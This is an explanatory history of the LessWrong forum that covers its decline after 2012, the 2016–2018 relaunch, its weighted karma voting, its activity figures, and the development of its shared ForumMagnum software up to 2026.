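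The affair came too late to explain why traffic fell in 2012, but it made political discussion more unpleasant, even for users who agreed with Eugine_Nier, and discouraged some people from coming back. In 2017, a user considering the plans for a new site wrote that thinking about these sockpuppets still made them less willing to write. The decline also made the abuse more effective. As the moderator who announced the later bans pointed out, one determined voter has a larger share of the votes when ordinary users vote less.

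### Who could fix it

Habryka, who later led the rebuilding of the site, thought most of these problems arose because nobody had the motivation, the mandate and the resources to solve them. He expected any online platform to get worse in those conditions, and thought that people who asked why LessWrong had declined should instead ask "why should it have succeeded?"

Users had been making the same complaint for some time. One user Vaniver quoted in 2015 said the people in control were running the site in "pure maintenance mode". In late 2016 Alexandros, whose data was used for the 2014 charts, could not tell who owned or moderated the site. He saw three organisations' logos at the top of the page and believed that Yudkowsky, who had left, still had a veto. He thought having part-time developers was hardly better than having none, because with none, another team might have stepped in.

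The old software was hard to change. According to one user, on at least five occasions a volunteer offered to make a few small changes to the Reddit code and gave up some weeks later with most of the work still to do. Habryka estimated that adding link posts, which send readers to an article on another site, would have taken three weeks of getting permission and finding a contractor who could understand the code. He had put off working on LessWrong for months because he hoped that Arbital, another website project, would solve the same problems, but it didn't.

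This better explains why LessWrong failed to recover than why its decline began. The ownership and the code were much the same in 2011, when the site was near its peak. Habryka also had a stake in the argument, since he was explaining why a team with a clear mandate would succeed where others had failed. By December 2015, money was not the main obstacle. Vaniver had spoken to Nate Soares at MIRI and to someone at Trike, who were willing to make changes and pay for them, and he had found a developer. He had also asked prominent former writers about returning together, and everyone who replied was interested. The site still lacked someone to take charge of it full time.

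### Alexander's eight reasons

On 15 August 2017 Alexander set out his own explanation in a comment on Reddit. It is the fullest account by one of the writers who left, and it has eight parts:

1. Yudkowsky could make decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one philosophy. When other people wrote about them, readers saw a bulletin board full of subjects that didn't interest them.
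2. He was also good at being neither dull nor an obvious crank. Most others ended up as one or the other, so whatever they posted, someone complained.
3. His subjects, such as AI, self-help and the faults of academia, attract cranks. Most of the sensible people who write about them still sound like cranks, and it became embarrassing to be seen on the site.
4. The community turned into a parody of itself, with excited posts in jargon that made other users cringe.
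5. The users ranged from Google engineers with physics doctorates to clever, confused 14-year-olds who didn't fit in at school. Little writing appealed to both.
6. The norm against politics was vague, and no one enforced it well. Campaigners from the left and the right turned up anyway, and Eugine_Nier used the karma system against people who disliked the far right.
7. No one was sure what separated Main from Discussion, and most people lost the confidence to post in Main. Some of those who still did were simply unaware of the norms, and their posts were the ones everybody saw.
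8. LessWrong got a bad reputation among rationalists, who moved to their own blogs, Tumblr or Facebook. Newcomers kept arriving at LessWrong because it was easy to find, and their posts confirmed its reputation.

Alexander expected the plans for a revival to fail because he thought they dealt only with the bad reputation and the fear of posting in Main.

Alexander's list explains well how a decline continues once it has started, since a reputation for bad posts drives away the people who could write better ones. It explains less well why the decline started when it did, because the odd subjects, the mixed audience and the vague rule on politics were all there while the site was growing. Alexander would presumably answer that Yudkowsky's talent had made up for them, but that would leave the growth between 2009 and 2012 unexplained.

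Habryka accepted most of the description but disagreed with the conclusions drawn from it. He argued that undergraduates also have naive ideas about their fields, and that they improve because someone explains what is wrong. He thought any community that takes in new people will produce some embarrassing writing, and that the old site's mistake was to show it to everybody. The top commenters he interviewed had typically needed three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often, and six to eight months before they posted often. He also denied that only Yudkowsky could write well on these subjects, and named Muehlhauser, Salamon and Alexander himself among those who could.

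### Facebook, search and the comparison with Wikipedia

All of these explanations concern LessWrong or its community, but the wider internet was changing in the same years. A similar fall in Wikipedia's readership suggests that some of the causes lay outside LessWrong. Vipul Naik (2017), in *Wikipedia pageviews*, found that desktop views of English Wikipedia had dropped by more than half since a peak between late 2012 and late 2013. For some types of page that should not go out of date, the drop was as much as 75 to 80 per cent.

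Naik estimated that the move to phones accounted for 10 to 40 percentage points of the fall, and changes in how automated traffic was counted for another 5 to 20. That left between 0 and 20 points unexplained. Total views by human readers, including those on phones, had declined by about 20 per cent since late 2013. Naik mainly suspected social media and changes to search engines of causing the remaining decline, and he noted that LessWrong's traffic had peaked at about the same time.

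LessWrong's decline matches Wikipedia's only approximately. LessWrong's traffic began to fall in early 2012, at least half a year before Wikipedia's desktop peak and well over a year before Wikipedia's total human readership began to fall. Wikipedia also kept adding articles and lengthening old ones while its readership declined, whereas LessWrong lost its writers as well as its readers.

Search and social media could still explain part of LessWrong's lost traffic. If many readers of its popular advice posts came from search engines, a change in Google's rankings could have removed thousands of visits without affecting regular users. This would help explain why survey turnout rose while page views fell.

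Facebook probably affected the regulars more directly. A writer could post a half-formed idea to friends there and not "get blasted", in the words of the contributor who described the rising standards. Some people also found likes from named friends more rewarding than an anonymous score. But Facebook discussions were hard to find a week later. By 2016 the conversation had spread over Slate Star Codex, the EA Forum, Tumblr, chat channels and many personal blogs. One user thought that people were missing good articles as a result, and perhaps writing fewer of them.

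### The case for letting it end

Some members didn't regard these losses as a failure. Vaniver compared LessWrong to a booster rocket, which lifts its payload to a certain height and then drops away. MIRI now had money, publicity and a research team, so Yudkowsky no longer needed to write essays to win support. A commenter in 2014 had asked whether a website that taught people to succeed in life was bound to destroy itself, since successful people spend less time arguing online.

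There is good evidence for this view. The 3,083 responses to the 2016 survey show that a large community still existed, and its organisers thought the community had moved rather than shrunk. Alexander's blog was getting more comments than ever. *My recollection of how this all got started* credits the diaspora with making the community more resilient, because members could no longer rely on Yudkowsky to lead them and had to organise themselves, first in local groups and then more widely.

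Yudkowsky had wanted a culture that would continue without him and keep producing new researchers. The site had freed him to do research, but it no longer did much for those who came after him. Old links still brought newcomers to LessWrong, where they found few of the writers they had heard about. On Tumblr, Alexander compared most of the remaining users to "unquiet spirits" who had moved into an abandoned building.

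The newcomers' problem was one of Vaniver's reasons for wanting a decision. He saw three jobs for the site: to gather the community's news and writing, to welcome and teach new people, and to help them find local groups. Other tools might do each job better. Reddit could collect links, and a wiki could explain concepts more clearly than separate essays. Local groups were already organising elsewhere, and LessWrong's map listed a meetup in Brussels among the five closest to his home in Austin, Texas.

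He therefore proposed either making LessWrong good at all three jobs or closing it to new posts and comments and keeping the archive online. He suggested closing it at the end of December 2015 or on 5 March 2016, the anniversary of the day ordinary users could first post. The wiki would stay open and direct visitors to the blogs and groups of the diaspora. Vaniver leaned heavily towards closing, but the site stayed open past both dates. In November 2016, Salamon called for the community to return to a single place of discussion.

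## The relaunch of 2016 to 2018

In November 2016, Anna Salamon asked the community to start writing in one place again in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (Salamon, 2016). She argued that the world faced a "deadly puzzle" and needed exceptionally good thinking to survive it, and that rationalists and effective altruists had a chance of helping. She admitted that this last claim sounded like hubris, but thought their record partly supported it.

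To help, they have to think cumulatively, each building on what others have worked out about AI safety, the wider state of the world and how to reason. This is easier in a single conversation, where people share terms, take some arguments as established, and respond when someone points out an error. Such a conversation needs a set of posts that everyone can assume the others have read.

LessWrong had once provided all this. By 2016, Salamon wrote, five aspiring rationalists at a gathering could no longer count on having read the same things. There was also no single place where people would reliably read and answer a post with enough upvotes, and where others would point it out if someone later ignored its evidence.

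### Replies to Salamon

The argument is weakest in claiming that people need a single place to think together. One user replied that good articles, such as the essay "Crony Beliefs", already spread without one. The answer in the thread was that most people may read an essay without knowing that the others have, so they still have to explain it before they can build on it, and that critics can't be sure the author will ever reply.

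Another user gave a more practical example, a friend who had written a book that might interest rationalists and wanted to know how to tell them about it. An announcement on LessWrong would once have been enough, but now the friend had to find out who was influential on Tumblr, Facebook and various blogs, and get to know them.

One commenter made the more basic objection that rationalists had no good reason to think themselves so much wiser than everyone else that they should mainly read one another. The commenter suspected ordinary in-group favouritism. Someone replied that economists mostly cite other economists, which hasn't fatally damaged economics. That supports having a shared literature, but doesn't show that the rationalists' literature was good enough to deserve so much of their attention.

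Salamon also saw that writers had little to gain from moving. Most of the benefit of a common forum goes to the community, so she asked people to treat posting there as a civic duty. She named Sarah Constantin, Ben Hoffman and Valentine Smith among those who planned to. But as one blogger explained, if an essay is also posted on LessWrong, Google may rank that copy above the original and treat the blog as a source of duplicates. Readers who expect to find everything on LessWrong also have less reason to visit the blog.

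Alexandros, the user who couldn't tell who owned the site, proposed an aggregator, a site that collects links and hosts discussion of them, modeled on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Writers would keep their independent blogs and gain visitors. He believed that LessWrong had lost Hanson on its first day by requiring people to post their work there. He also thought the name had "brand rust", like Myspace or Yahoo, and wanted to archive the old site.

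Alexandros thought the new site, whatever its form, would fail without clear ownership, a dedicated leader and broad support for a simple plan. The people who rebuilt LessWrong kept its name and continued to host essays, but they agreed with him that it needed an owner.

### A benevolent dictator

Alexandros had asked for a "benevolent dictator for life", open-source programmers' half-joking title for the person with the final say over a project. Salamon proposed Vaniver, who would be able to set the community's norms, including the one on politics, decide on changes to the site and raise money for it. He already had an administrator's technical powers, but she suspected that he often deferred to people who spent little time on LessWrong.

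At least half a dozen users agreed. One worried that they were choosing Vaniver only because he was well known, and another wanted to consider more candidates. Vaniver shared the second concern, so he held off accepting to give people time to suggest someone else. He also thought about collecting names anonymously, but couldn't see how to convince people that a system he had set up was anonymous.

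None of these users could give him the site. One of them asked who could, and suggested that transferring the domain name would be enough to show that the new leader had real authority. Another participant liked the idea and offered to raise it with Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at MIRI, and with Matt Fallshaw, who ran Trike Apps. The votes in the thread therefore mattered mainly as evidence of support that Salamon and others could show the owners.

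In September 2017 Habryka wrote that the community had "somewhat unanimously" declared Vaniver its dictator. According to the wiki page on LessWrong, Vaniver then gave Habryka the authority to form a team and launch the new site. Vaniver explained in *Leaving beta* (2018) that he had taken on the job because he thought he cared more than anyone else about keeping LessWrong alive, but that he was not a web developer or a good project manager, and progress had been slow. He became the team's "senior rationalist", advising on what the site should do and why, while Habryka, Arnold and Pace did most of the work.

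### Waiting for Arbital

The team behind the website Arbital had been trying to build a platform for intuitive explanations of mathematics, which proved harder to expand than they had expected. About two weeks before joining the discussion of Salamon's post, they had switched to building a place for truth-seeking debate, which they said had been their long-term goal. LessWrong's users therefore had a second possible place for their discussions, and software developers were already working on it.

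Alexandros thought the prospect was harmful because a new site needs many people to commit to it at once, and a vague promise of something better makes them wait. He wrote that he would make exactly this kind of promise if he wanted nothing to change for a few more years. Another user was excited by Arbital's news but advised the community to keep using LessWrong in the meantime.

Habryka was one of those who waited for Arbital, although he later admitted that it had never really promised to solve LessWrong's problems. When its plan failed, he had "wasted months of precious time". By mid-September 2017 he had been the main person working on the new site for four months, so he must have started around May, about half a year after Salamon's post.

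Because the site had no full-time developer, users could only guess what repairs would cost. One estimated $10,000 for about 100 hours of work. Another estimated $100,000 or more, because any programmer would first have to learn the old Reddit code, and offered to rewrite the site from scratch in a year for slightly less than that. The team that did the work started with $90,000 in donations.

### The plan of September 2017

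Habryka published his plan in September 2017, after dozens of interviews with users. He wanted to keep what he thought the old site had done well: people without credentials could contribute, long arguments got patient readers, and participants sometimes gave their true reasons for a belief instead of every argument for it.

He put the lack of a mandate first but considered it solved, because he and Vaniver now had the owners' agreement, money and time. With the new code, he could add link posts in an afternoon instead of three weeks. Three problems remained:

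| Problem | What the team built or planned |
|---|---|
| People forgot good ideas instead of building on them | A library on the frontpage; collections of posts that any user could put together; a record of what each reader had read |
| Readers had to search through weak posts for good ones | Posts that started on the author's own page; promotion by moderators and trusted users; about three featured posts a week; weighted votes |
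| Moderators couldn't deal with abuse or teach newcomers | Tools to cancel a user's votes and see who had voted; a larger group of moderators with limited powers |

Habryka thought the first problem was the biggest, and he explained it by comparing the rationalist community with physics. Physicists publish new ideas in journals, and the best ones end up in textbooks, which the next generation reads before writing papers. He wrote that the rationalist community was like physics with no journals and a single textbook about ten years old. Its members had spent years arguing on Facebook, where good discussions soon disappeared.

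The new library was meant to hold the site's textbooks. It opened with the book version of the Sequences, Alexander's *Codex* and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and Habryka expected the selection to change as people wrote better works or found faults in the existing ones. Readers could vote and comment on collections as well as on individual posts. Those who had read a whole collection could display a badge beside their username, so others knew what background to assume in an argument. This was the closest the software came to Salamon's idea of common reading.

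The second problem caused many of Alexander's complaints. The site would show a new post only on its author's page and to the author's followers, so that newcomers could write naive essays without everyone seeing them. A moderator could move a post to the frontpage, and so could an author with enough karma. Under the old system, only a few editors could do this.

For the third problem, Habryka and Arnold were building tools against the kind of abuse Eugine_Nier had carried on for years. Moderators would be able to set all of a user's votes to zero, past and future, and see an account's IP address. Trusted users, called the "Sunshine Regiment", would help them and could suspend a heated thread for a while or post a visible reminder of the norms. One reader disliked the name because it sounded subcultural and might put off outside experts. Habryka replied that online communities fail far more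 often because they are boring than because they are weird.

### How much a vote would count

On the old site, every user's vote on the same item counted equally. Habryka thought people who regularly had real insights were better at recognising them in others, so he gave users with more karma a heavier vote. The weight was the logarithm of the user's karma to base 5, which means the power to which 5 must be raised to give that number:

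| Karma | As a power of 5 | Weight of one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5² | 2 |
| 625 | 5⁴ | 4 |
| 3,125 | 5⁵ | 5 |

A user has to multiply their karma by five to add one point to their vote. The user with 3,125 karma has 125 times as much karma as the user with 25, but only two and a half times the voting power. Three people with 25 karma each can outvote that user by six points to five. The formula therefore favoured established users only mildly, and would have done little to stop someone with several false accounts. Taken literally, it also gives a person with one karma point a vote worth nothing, so a working version needs a minimum.

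A member of the team later described the live system as closer to base 3, with heavy rounding. Before rounding, moving to base 3 makes every vote about 1.46 times heavier and leaves the ratio between any two users' vote weights the same.

Habryka was also experimenting with a more ambitious system based on PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. Users would gain standing from the upvotes of people with high standing. This definition is circular, but the scores can be calculated with linear algebra. One reader warned that the calculation had to start from a few already trusted accounts, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by creating many accounts that upvoted one another.

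The simpler system had critics too. In *Dynamic Karma and Static Karma*, a user objected that a single number was used both to show readers whether someone's writing was worth their attention and to set how much that person could influence everyone else's score. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* later argued that the weights gave well-known users too much of the front page and too many of the top places among the comments. The underlying concern was that status already distorts people's judgement in ways they don't notice, and that heavier votes for high-status users make this worse. This is a problem for Habryka's assumption, since karma can come from popularity as well as insight.

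### Beta, book and ballot

The new site first ran at a temporary address, lesserwrong.com. The *Timeline of the rationality community* records a welcome post there on 18 June 2017. The open beta began on 20 September, and the team had promised a vote at the end. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) called the vote an "escape valve" in case the new site was a mistake. Only users who already had more than 1,000 karma in mid-September could vote, so nobody could qualify by posting during the beta.

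The new site also needed content, so the team asked Yudkowsky to post *Inadequate Equilibria*, his short book about when a person can expect to do better than experts and institutions. He posted the first chapter on 28 October, five weeks into the open beta, and the others followed as a series.

In March 2018 Vaniver announced the vote. The move would not happen if more than half of the voters opposed it, but he warned that the alternative was "not great". Trike no longer wanted to maintain the old site because security updates had become difficult, and unless another team took over, the site would probably become a static archive. Vaniver also repeated his earlier worry that the old site put newcomers off.

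The objections to the new site were mostly practical. It relied heavily on JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and was slow or unusable on old computers. One user couldn't log in to the new site and expected to lose access to the old one, which would leave no way to report the fault. The team fixed one of the bugs within days. Several people recommended GreaterWrong, a faster interface to the same posts and comments, and its developer fixed other reported problems during the discussion. In the replies to *Leaving beta* on the new site, a user protested that the features for local meetups were barely tested, although meetups were the community's main source of new members. The team agreed that the meetup features mattered and said it had built them last of the core features.

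*LW Migration Announcement* (2018) reported that, of 376 eligible users, 102 voted to move and 15 to archive the site, or 87 per cent in favour on a turnout of 31 per cent. The result shows that very few of the most established users objected strongly enough to vote against the move. It is weaker evidence of enthusiasm, because more than two thirds didn't vote and nobody could vote to keep the old site running. On the evening of 22 March the main address began to point to the new site. Old links still worked, and users kept their karma.

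### Activity after the relaunch

The best figures on the first year and a half come from Ruben Bloom, who worked for the team. In *Data analysis of LW* (Bloom, 2019), he compared activity up to May 2019 with the site's whole history. Posting, voting and viewing all began to rise in September and October 2017. The number of people who posted each month returned to about 75 per cent of its earlier levels. The monthly numbers of new users who voted and who viewed pages while logged in were higher than at any time on the old site.

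Comments did not recover. Bloom found that far fewer people commented than before the decline, though about half of those who did were long-standing users. He suspected that people had once used LessWrong for casual conversation they now had on Facebook, and that the new site served a different purpose. The rise in median post length from about 500 words to about 1,000 supports this. The new median was close to the old figure for Main, where people had put their more serious essays.

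People also visited less often and left sooner:

| Measure | Old site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Days a month on which the median user visited | 4 to 5 (up to 2014) | 2 to 3 |
| New users who returned in the first month | About 30% | About 30% |
| New users still returning after three months | About 20% | About 5% |

Bloom had little confidence in the figures for returning users, which came from a quick look at the data. Some of the other numbers are uncertain too, because many old users probably opened new accounts in 2017 and the analysis counts them as newcomers. It also leaves out logged-out readers, who viewed more than ten times as many pages as logged-in users.

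If the figures are roughly right, the relaunch stopped the decline and brought activity to a new level. After that, new users replaced those who left, and most measures stayed flat. One reader thought a site that gave people a lot of value should grow without trying. Bloom agreed that LessWrong probably wasn't giving its users that much value yet, and said the team had not found a reliable way to produce intellectual progress.

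The shortage of comments matters particularly for Salamon's argument because she wanted people to answer one another and correct one another's mistakes, which happens mostly in comments. Votes and page views can show that people are reading the same posts again, but not whether they have resumed discussing them.

The evidence for the next two years is thinner. According to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* article, activity recovered and then remained steady. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere (2021) counted new users who had gone on to earn 500 or 1,000 karma. He concluded that the recovery was real and that the site was gaining about ten highly engaged new users a year. Only 14 people who had joined since the start of 2019 had passed 500 karma, but recent arrivals had had less time to earn it. About three of the 14 worked for organisations linked to effective altruism,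 so the site was not simply republishing the work of professional researchers.

Sempere also tried to estimate the value of the writing. Readers cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020, and he assumed that 100 votes corresponded to two weeks of a researcher's work. That gives 800 weeks, or about 17 years of research by his reckoning. LessWrong had around six staff, so each supported nearly three years of research that year.

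The exchange rate between votes and research is a guess, and people also vote for posts that contain no research. But the conclusion would hold even if the rate were quite wrong, since the output would still match the staff's own working time if 100 votes represented only about four days of research. A more serious problem, which Sempere acknowledged, is that people might have written the same posts elsewhere. MIRI employees, whose job was research, wrote about a quarter of the most upvoted posts.

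### Software, staff or writers

The new software, the full-time team and a new book by the site's most famous author all came within a few months of each other. Activity began to rise at the same time, so monthly figures can't show which of the three caused the increase.

Salamon's appeal the previous winter brought some writers back while the site still had its old code and part-time maintenance. Page views rose a little, but by the following summer the site had almost no new commenters. This suggests that goodwill and a few good posts weren't enough by themselves, though too few writers may have returned, or the old site may have been too unpleasant, for this to be a fair test.

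*Inadequate Equilibria* may have brought many people to the new site, but one short book can't explain why they were still active in 2019. Bloom found that many of LessWrong's most important past contributors were visiting the new site but posting and commenting far less than they once had. By 2019, about 60 per cent of voters had cast their first vote within the previous two years, though some of these were old users with new accounts.

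The team and its software are therefore the more likely reasons that the recovery lasted, but their effects are hard to separate because the same few people wrote the code, chose the featured posts, dealt with abuse and persuaded Yudkowsky to publish his book on the site. One commenter on Salamon's post had expected paid work to make the difference, and compared LessWrong to a car company whose customers ask for cupholders for ten years but where nobody has the job of adding them.

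## ForumMagnum, the shared forum software

ForumMagnum is the open-source software that runs LessWrong. The site's team wrote it in 2017 to replace the old copy of Reddit's code, and two related forums adopted it in 2018. For a long time, the LessWrong and Effective Altruism (EA) Forum teams both developed it, and they named it ForumMagnum in 2021.

### From Reddit's code to a web application

In 2017 LessWrong's developers told potential volunteers that Reddit's code was hard to extend because it was old, complex and monolithic. Abuse through false accounts may have made replacing it urgent. In a comment on *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, an essay about the software's design, one user thought the struggle against a single abuser had changed the rewrite from nice to have to necessary for the community's survival. Habryka's 2017 plan put less emphasis on the abuse.

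The new program combined several existing tools:

- Meteor ran the program on the server and connected it to readers' browsers.
- Vulcan, a framework built on Meteor, supplied the parts that most forums need, such as user accounts, posts and votes. Developers could switch each part on or off.
- React, which came from Facebook, makes pages out of components. A vote button is one component, so a developer can change it once and the change appears wherever the button does.
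- GraphQL is the language a browser uses to request data from the server. A page can ask for a post's title, author and score and receive only those.
- MongoDB stored the posts, comments and votes.

The old site's server built each finished page and sent it to the reader. On the new site, the browser first loads a program that builds the page and updates it as the reader clicks, so the site is slower to start but responds faster afterwards.

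ForumMagnum was very slow at first. A developer who replied to *Does anyone else feel LessWrong is slow* said that, in the months after the rewrite, a reader could crash the server handling their requests by quickly opening several essays from the Sequences in new tabs. The developer blamed libraries that were "not exactly production-ready". A colleague also admitted to early design mistakes that had been hard to undo. The team had recommended the tools for their excellent documentation.

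The developers then replaced much of this foundation. They made their own copy of Vulcan and changed it considerably. They also began moving from JavaScript to TypeScript, a version of the language in which programmers label kinds of data so that software can catch mismatches. By 2024 the setup instructions in LessWrong's *Forum Magnum* required Node, a program for running JavaScript on a server, and Postgres, a database that keeps information in tables, but did not mention Meteor.

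The move from MongoDB to Postgres shows how early choices caused problems later. Databases use indexes, which work like the index of a book, to find records without reading all of them. MongoDB allows at most 64 indexes per collection of records. LessWrong had reached that limit in one collection, and even removing an unused index could take the site down. In *Recent Database Migration*, a developer explained that the team had concentrated on releasing features quickly.

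### One program, several sites

The "forumType" setting selects which site the program runs. Each site has its own frontpage and visual style but shares most other components, some of which behave differently from site to site. For example, LessWrong lets readers attach labels such as "Changed My Mind" to a comment. The EA Forum had a different set of labels, and the Progress Forum, another site using the code, had none.

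The LessWrong and EA Forum teams put their changes into one main version, and each team copied that version to its live site when it was ready. They often made a change apply to only one forum. They coordinated through chat and video meetings and by reviewing each other's code.

The sites do not all share data. LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum use the same database and accounts, so Alignment Forum posts can appear on LessWrong without anyone copying them. Any LessWrong user in good standing can comment on them there. Those comments appear on the Alignment Forum only if their author is a member or a member promotes them.

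A researcher who isn't a member can also submit a post to the Alignment Forum. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, it then takes this route:

1. The post appears on LessWrong immediately, and anyone can discuss it there.
2. It also enters a review queue for the Alignment Forum.
3. The administrators decide within three days. They can look at the discussion on LessWrong, where interest from several members suggests that the post is suitable.
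4. If they accept it, it appears on both sites and the author can answer comments on it. If they reject it, it stays on LessWrong and the author gets at least a sentence of explanation.

The forum had only about 50 to 100 full members in 2021, and being a professional alignment researcher was not enough to qualify. Members had a quiet place to talk, and newcomers still had a way to join.

The EA Forum and LessWrong have separate databases, so a post that appears on both needs a copy on each. In the discussion of *What's changing with the new Forum*, an EA Forum developer expected that a future cross-posting button would keep the comments separate, because the two forums had different moderation rules and subjects. The EA Forum later added a button for cross-posting to LessWrong.

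### Which forums have used it

The first version of the EA Forum was also built from a copy of LessWrong's code, which was itself a copy of Reddit's. The forum's original code still exists under the name Effective Altruist Forum. Trike Apps, which had also hosted LessWrong, hosted the forum and planned to stop at the end of 2018.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had taken over the EA Forum in 2017, considered repairing the old code, adapting a ready-made forum program, writing a new one, or using LessWrong's. It chose LessWrong's because the two communities had similar aims and the LessWrong team had already moved data from a nearly identical site. CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* acknowledged the risk of relying on young software without a large company or many volunteers supporting it. CEA planned to stay close to LessWrong's version so that people who knew the code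 would continue to do most of the maintenance.

The Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site that MIRI had run for two years. The team imported the older site's posts and redirected its links (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*).

| Site | Start on the new code | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Open beta in September 2017, full launch in March 2018 | Uses the version the team converted in 2025 |
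| AI Alignment Forum | Beta on 10 July 2018, launch on 29 October 2018 | Shares LessWrong's code and database |
| EA Forum | Launch announced on 8 November 2018 | Moving to its own code |

The Alignment Forum's dates come from Pablo (2022), in the EA Forum's wiki, and the EA Forum's come from Habryka (2018), *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched*. The Alignment Forum's entry for late 2026 is based partly on its guide for newcomers, which still described the shared database that November, in wording from 2021. The Progress Forum, for people who study what causes scientific and material progress, started using the code later, and it is unclear whether it still does. The meditation company Waking Up has kept a copy of LessWrong's code, but this doesn't show that it opened a forum, since anyone can copy open-source software.

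Few other communities adopted the software, although some wanted to. *Consider using LessWrong / Effective Altruism forum software*, a post on an unrelated community's forum, praised the design but called the code "pseudo-open source". The code had no proper installation instructions, and its developers did not host forums for other people. One developer estimated that setting up a new site would take a skilled engineer one to two weeks.

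A member of the LessWrong team said that the teams' business was the forums rather than the software behind them, comparing the forums to cars and ForumMagnum to an engine. Nobody had the job of making the software easy for others to install.

### GreaterWrong

GreaterWrong is an independent website for reading and writing on LessWrong. *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0* (saturn, 2018) announced it on 19 February 2018, when the new LessWrong was still in beta. The user clone of saturn built the site with Said Achmiz, who designed the visual themes and wrote much of the code that runs in the browser.

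GreaterWrong displays LessWrong posts and comments in a simpler layout. It requests them from LessWrong through GraphQL when a reader opens a page, rather than storing a separate set. Users can log in with their LessWrong accounts, and what they write appears on both sites. This was possible because the 2017 design separated the stored data from the pages that display it.

GreaterWrong was faster than LessWrong on old computers and phones. It also let readers move between new comments with the keyboard, browse the best posts of past years and choose from six themes. One user described LessWrong as a site for "click-happy" people and GreaterWrong as one for "tab-happy" people, who open many pages and read them slowly.

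In the replies to *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0*, a reader trusted these developers but worried about people getting into the habit of typing their LessWrong passwords into other people's websites. The GreaterWrong developer shared the concern and hoped to add a login system that would never show him the password.

The LessWrong team welcomed the competition from GreaterWrong. One member's favourite GreaterWrong feature was its automatic table of contents, which the team had planned but not yet built. GreaterWrong was fast partly because it initially had no meetup pages, recommendations or administrators' tools. It also depended on an interface that LessWrong had barely documented and was still changing.

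GreaterWrong later added versions for the EA Forum and Arbital's archived content. Its EA Forum version was still showing new posts in mid-2026.

### What the teams gained and lost by sharing

LessWrong and the EA Forum adopted features from each other. The EA Forum team thanked LessWrong's developers for the separate vote on agreement. LessWrong borrowed frontpage sections such as "Popular comments" from the EA Forum, and *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes* cites this as evidence of the sections' value. The EA Forum team did much of the hard work for the move to Postgres, and a LessWrong developer doubted that it would have been worth the effort for LessWrong alone.

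Sharing code also made some work harder. One redesign of the EA Forum changed about 4,500 lines of code, and its developers had to keep LessWrong working as before. A component that serves several sites accumulates exceptions for each, and anyone who changes it has to understand them all.

The 2018 plan would give the EA Forum LessWrong's voting system, in which a strong vote counted for six points from a user with 1,000 karma and one point from a new account. One commenter suspected that karma might subtly harm a community, much as likes affect people's motivation on Facebook, and did not want two related communities to run the same experiment. If the design was bad, both would suffer, and there would be no similar community without it to compare them with.

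Later experience with agreement voting gives some support to this worry. After both forums had adopted it, a LessWrong developer thought the extra vote had helped only a little to separate groupthink from judgements of quality, because people still gave their strongest upvotes to comments they felt a tribal pull towards.

### The rewrite of 2025

By 2025, new work on ForumMagnum had become slow, as had happened with the code it replaced. LessWrong's developers converted it to Next.js, a framework for React sites that they already used for their other projects. They also moved LessWrong from Amazon's hosting service to Vercel's.

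In the discussion of *LessWrong is migrating hosting providers (report bugs!)*, Habryka gave several practical reasons for the move. Releasing a new version on Amazon's service took more than 20 minutes, and reversing it took just as long. As a result, several faulty releases had kept the site down for about an hour when it might have been fixed in five minutes. The new system could also create a working preview of each proposed change, and some of React's newest features were hard to use without Next.js.

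A colleague was more concerned about the project-specific conventions that had built up in the code. Lightcone's developers work on many projects, and someone who spent one month in three on LessWrong had to keep relearning these conventions. The colleague had sometimes asked Habryka for the standard way to do something, followed his answer, and then heard from another reviewer that the method was being phased out.

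Another reason was that the colleague found AI coding assistants worked much better with Next.js, probably because their training data included far more of it than of LessWrong's unusual mixture of tools. AI also did part of the conversion. Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, described "some extremely large AI generated changes" to the existing code.

The project took about eight months of staff time. Jim, a developer who had worked on it, thought it was a mistake at the beginning and still thought so at the end. Habryka replied, "May history judge who was right in the end." Another staff member predicted that they would still disagree a year later because they valued different things.

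Some readers were puzzled too. One, who preferred GreaterWrong, argued that a forum's server could simply send finished pages, as older websites do. Habryka answered that a site as complex as LessWrong should behave like an application, without returning to the server for every click. The whole team, including Jim, was happy to keep React, so his objection was different. Another reader feared that Vercel would automatically add capacity during a flood of automated visits and send a huge bill. The team had kept its existing firewall and could set a spending limit, though the site would go offline if it reached that limit.

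Before the switch, the developers expected the front page to take perhaps 20 to 30 per cent longer to load at first. By December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the site was faster than it had ever been, and that coding assistants had much less trouble with the code, even allowing for their own improvement that year. The speed is easy to check, but the benefit to coding assistants is harder to judge, because they were improving while the code changed and Lightcone was assessing a rewrite it had paid for. Giving the same assistant similar tasks in the old and new code would allow a fair comparison.

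### The EA Forum leaves

On 29 June 2026 Etherington, one of the EA Forum's developers, announced that the team was writing a separate program instead of following LessWrong's conversion, though it would also use Next.js. The old code was slow to change and expensive to host, server crashes took a long time to fix, and CEA now had less than one full-time engineer for the forum. He thought LessWrong's approach had worked well for LessWrong but did not suit the EA Forum.

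His team is replacing the site one page at a time. The first release covered the home page, the post page and a few minor ones, which together receive just over 80 per cent of the traffic. He expected the rest to take 12 to 18 months, so the old code may remain in use until the end of 2027. In *EA Forum Update*, the team estimated that the finished site would save between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year.

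In 2018 CEA decided against writing its own software because this would duplicate LessWrong's work. Eight years later, with fewer engineers, it chose to write its own. One commenter was wary of rewrites but thought AI had changed the tradeoffs. If AI makes code easy enough to write, a small team saves less work by sharing a program and may prefer one it fully understands.

The forums still have connections to maintain, such as cross-posting. After the change, a user who tried to cross-post to LessWrong got an error. An AI model the user asked to investigate concluded that the EA Forum's new program was intercepting a request that only the old one could handle.

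## Who runs LessWrong and who pays for it

LessWrong sells nothing and carries no advertising, so its staff depend on donors. In 2017 a few people ran it, some of them part-time. The nonprofit that now runs it also owns a former hotel, on which it owes $20 million.

### From volunteers to a paid team

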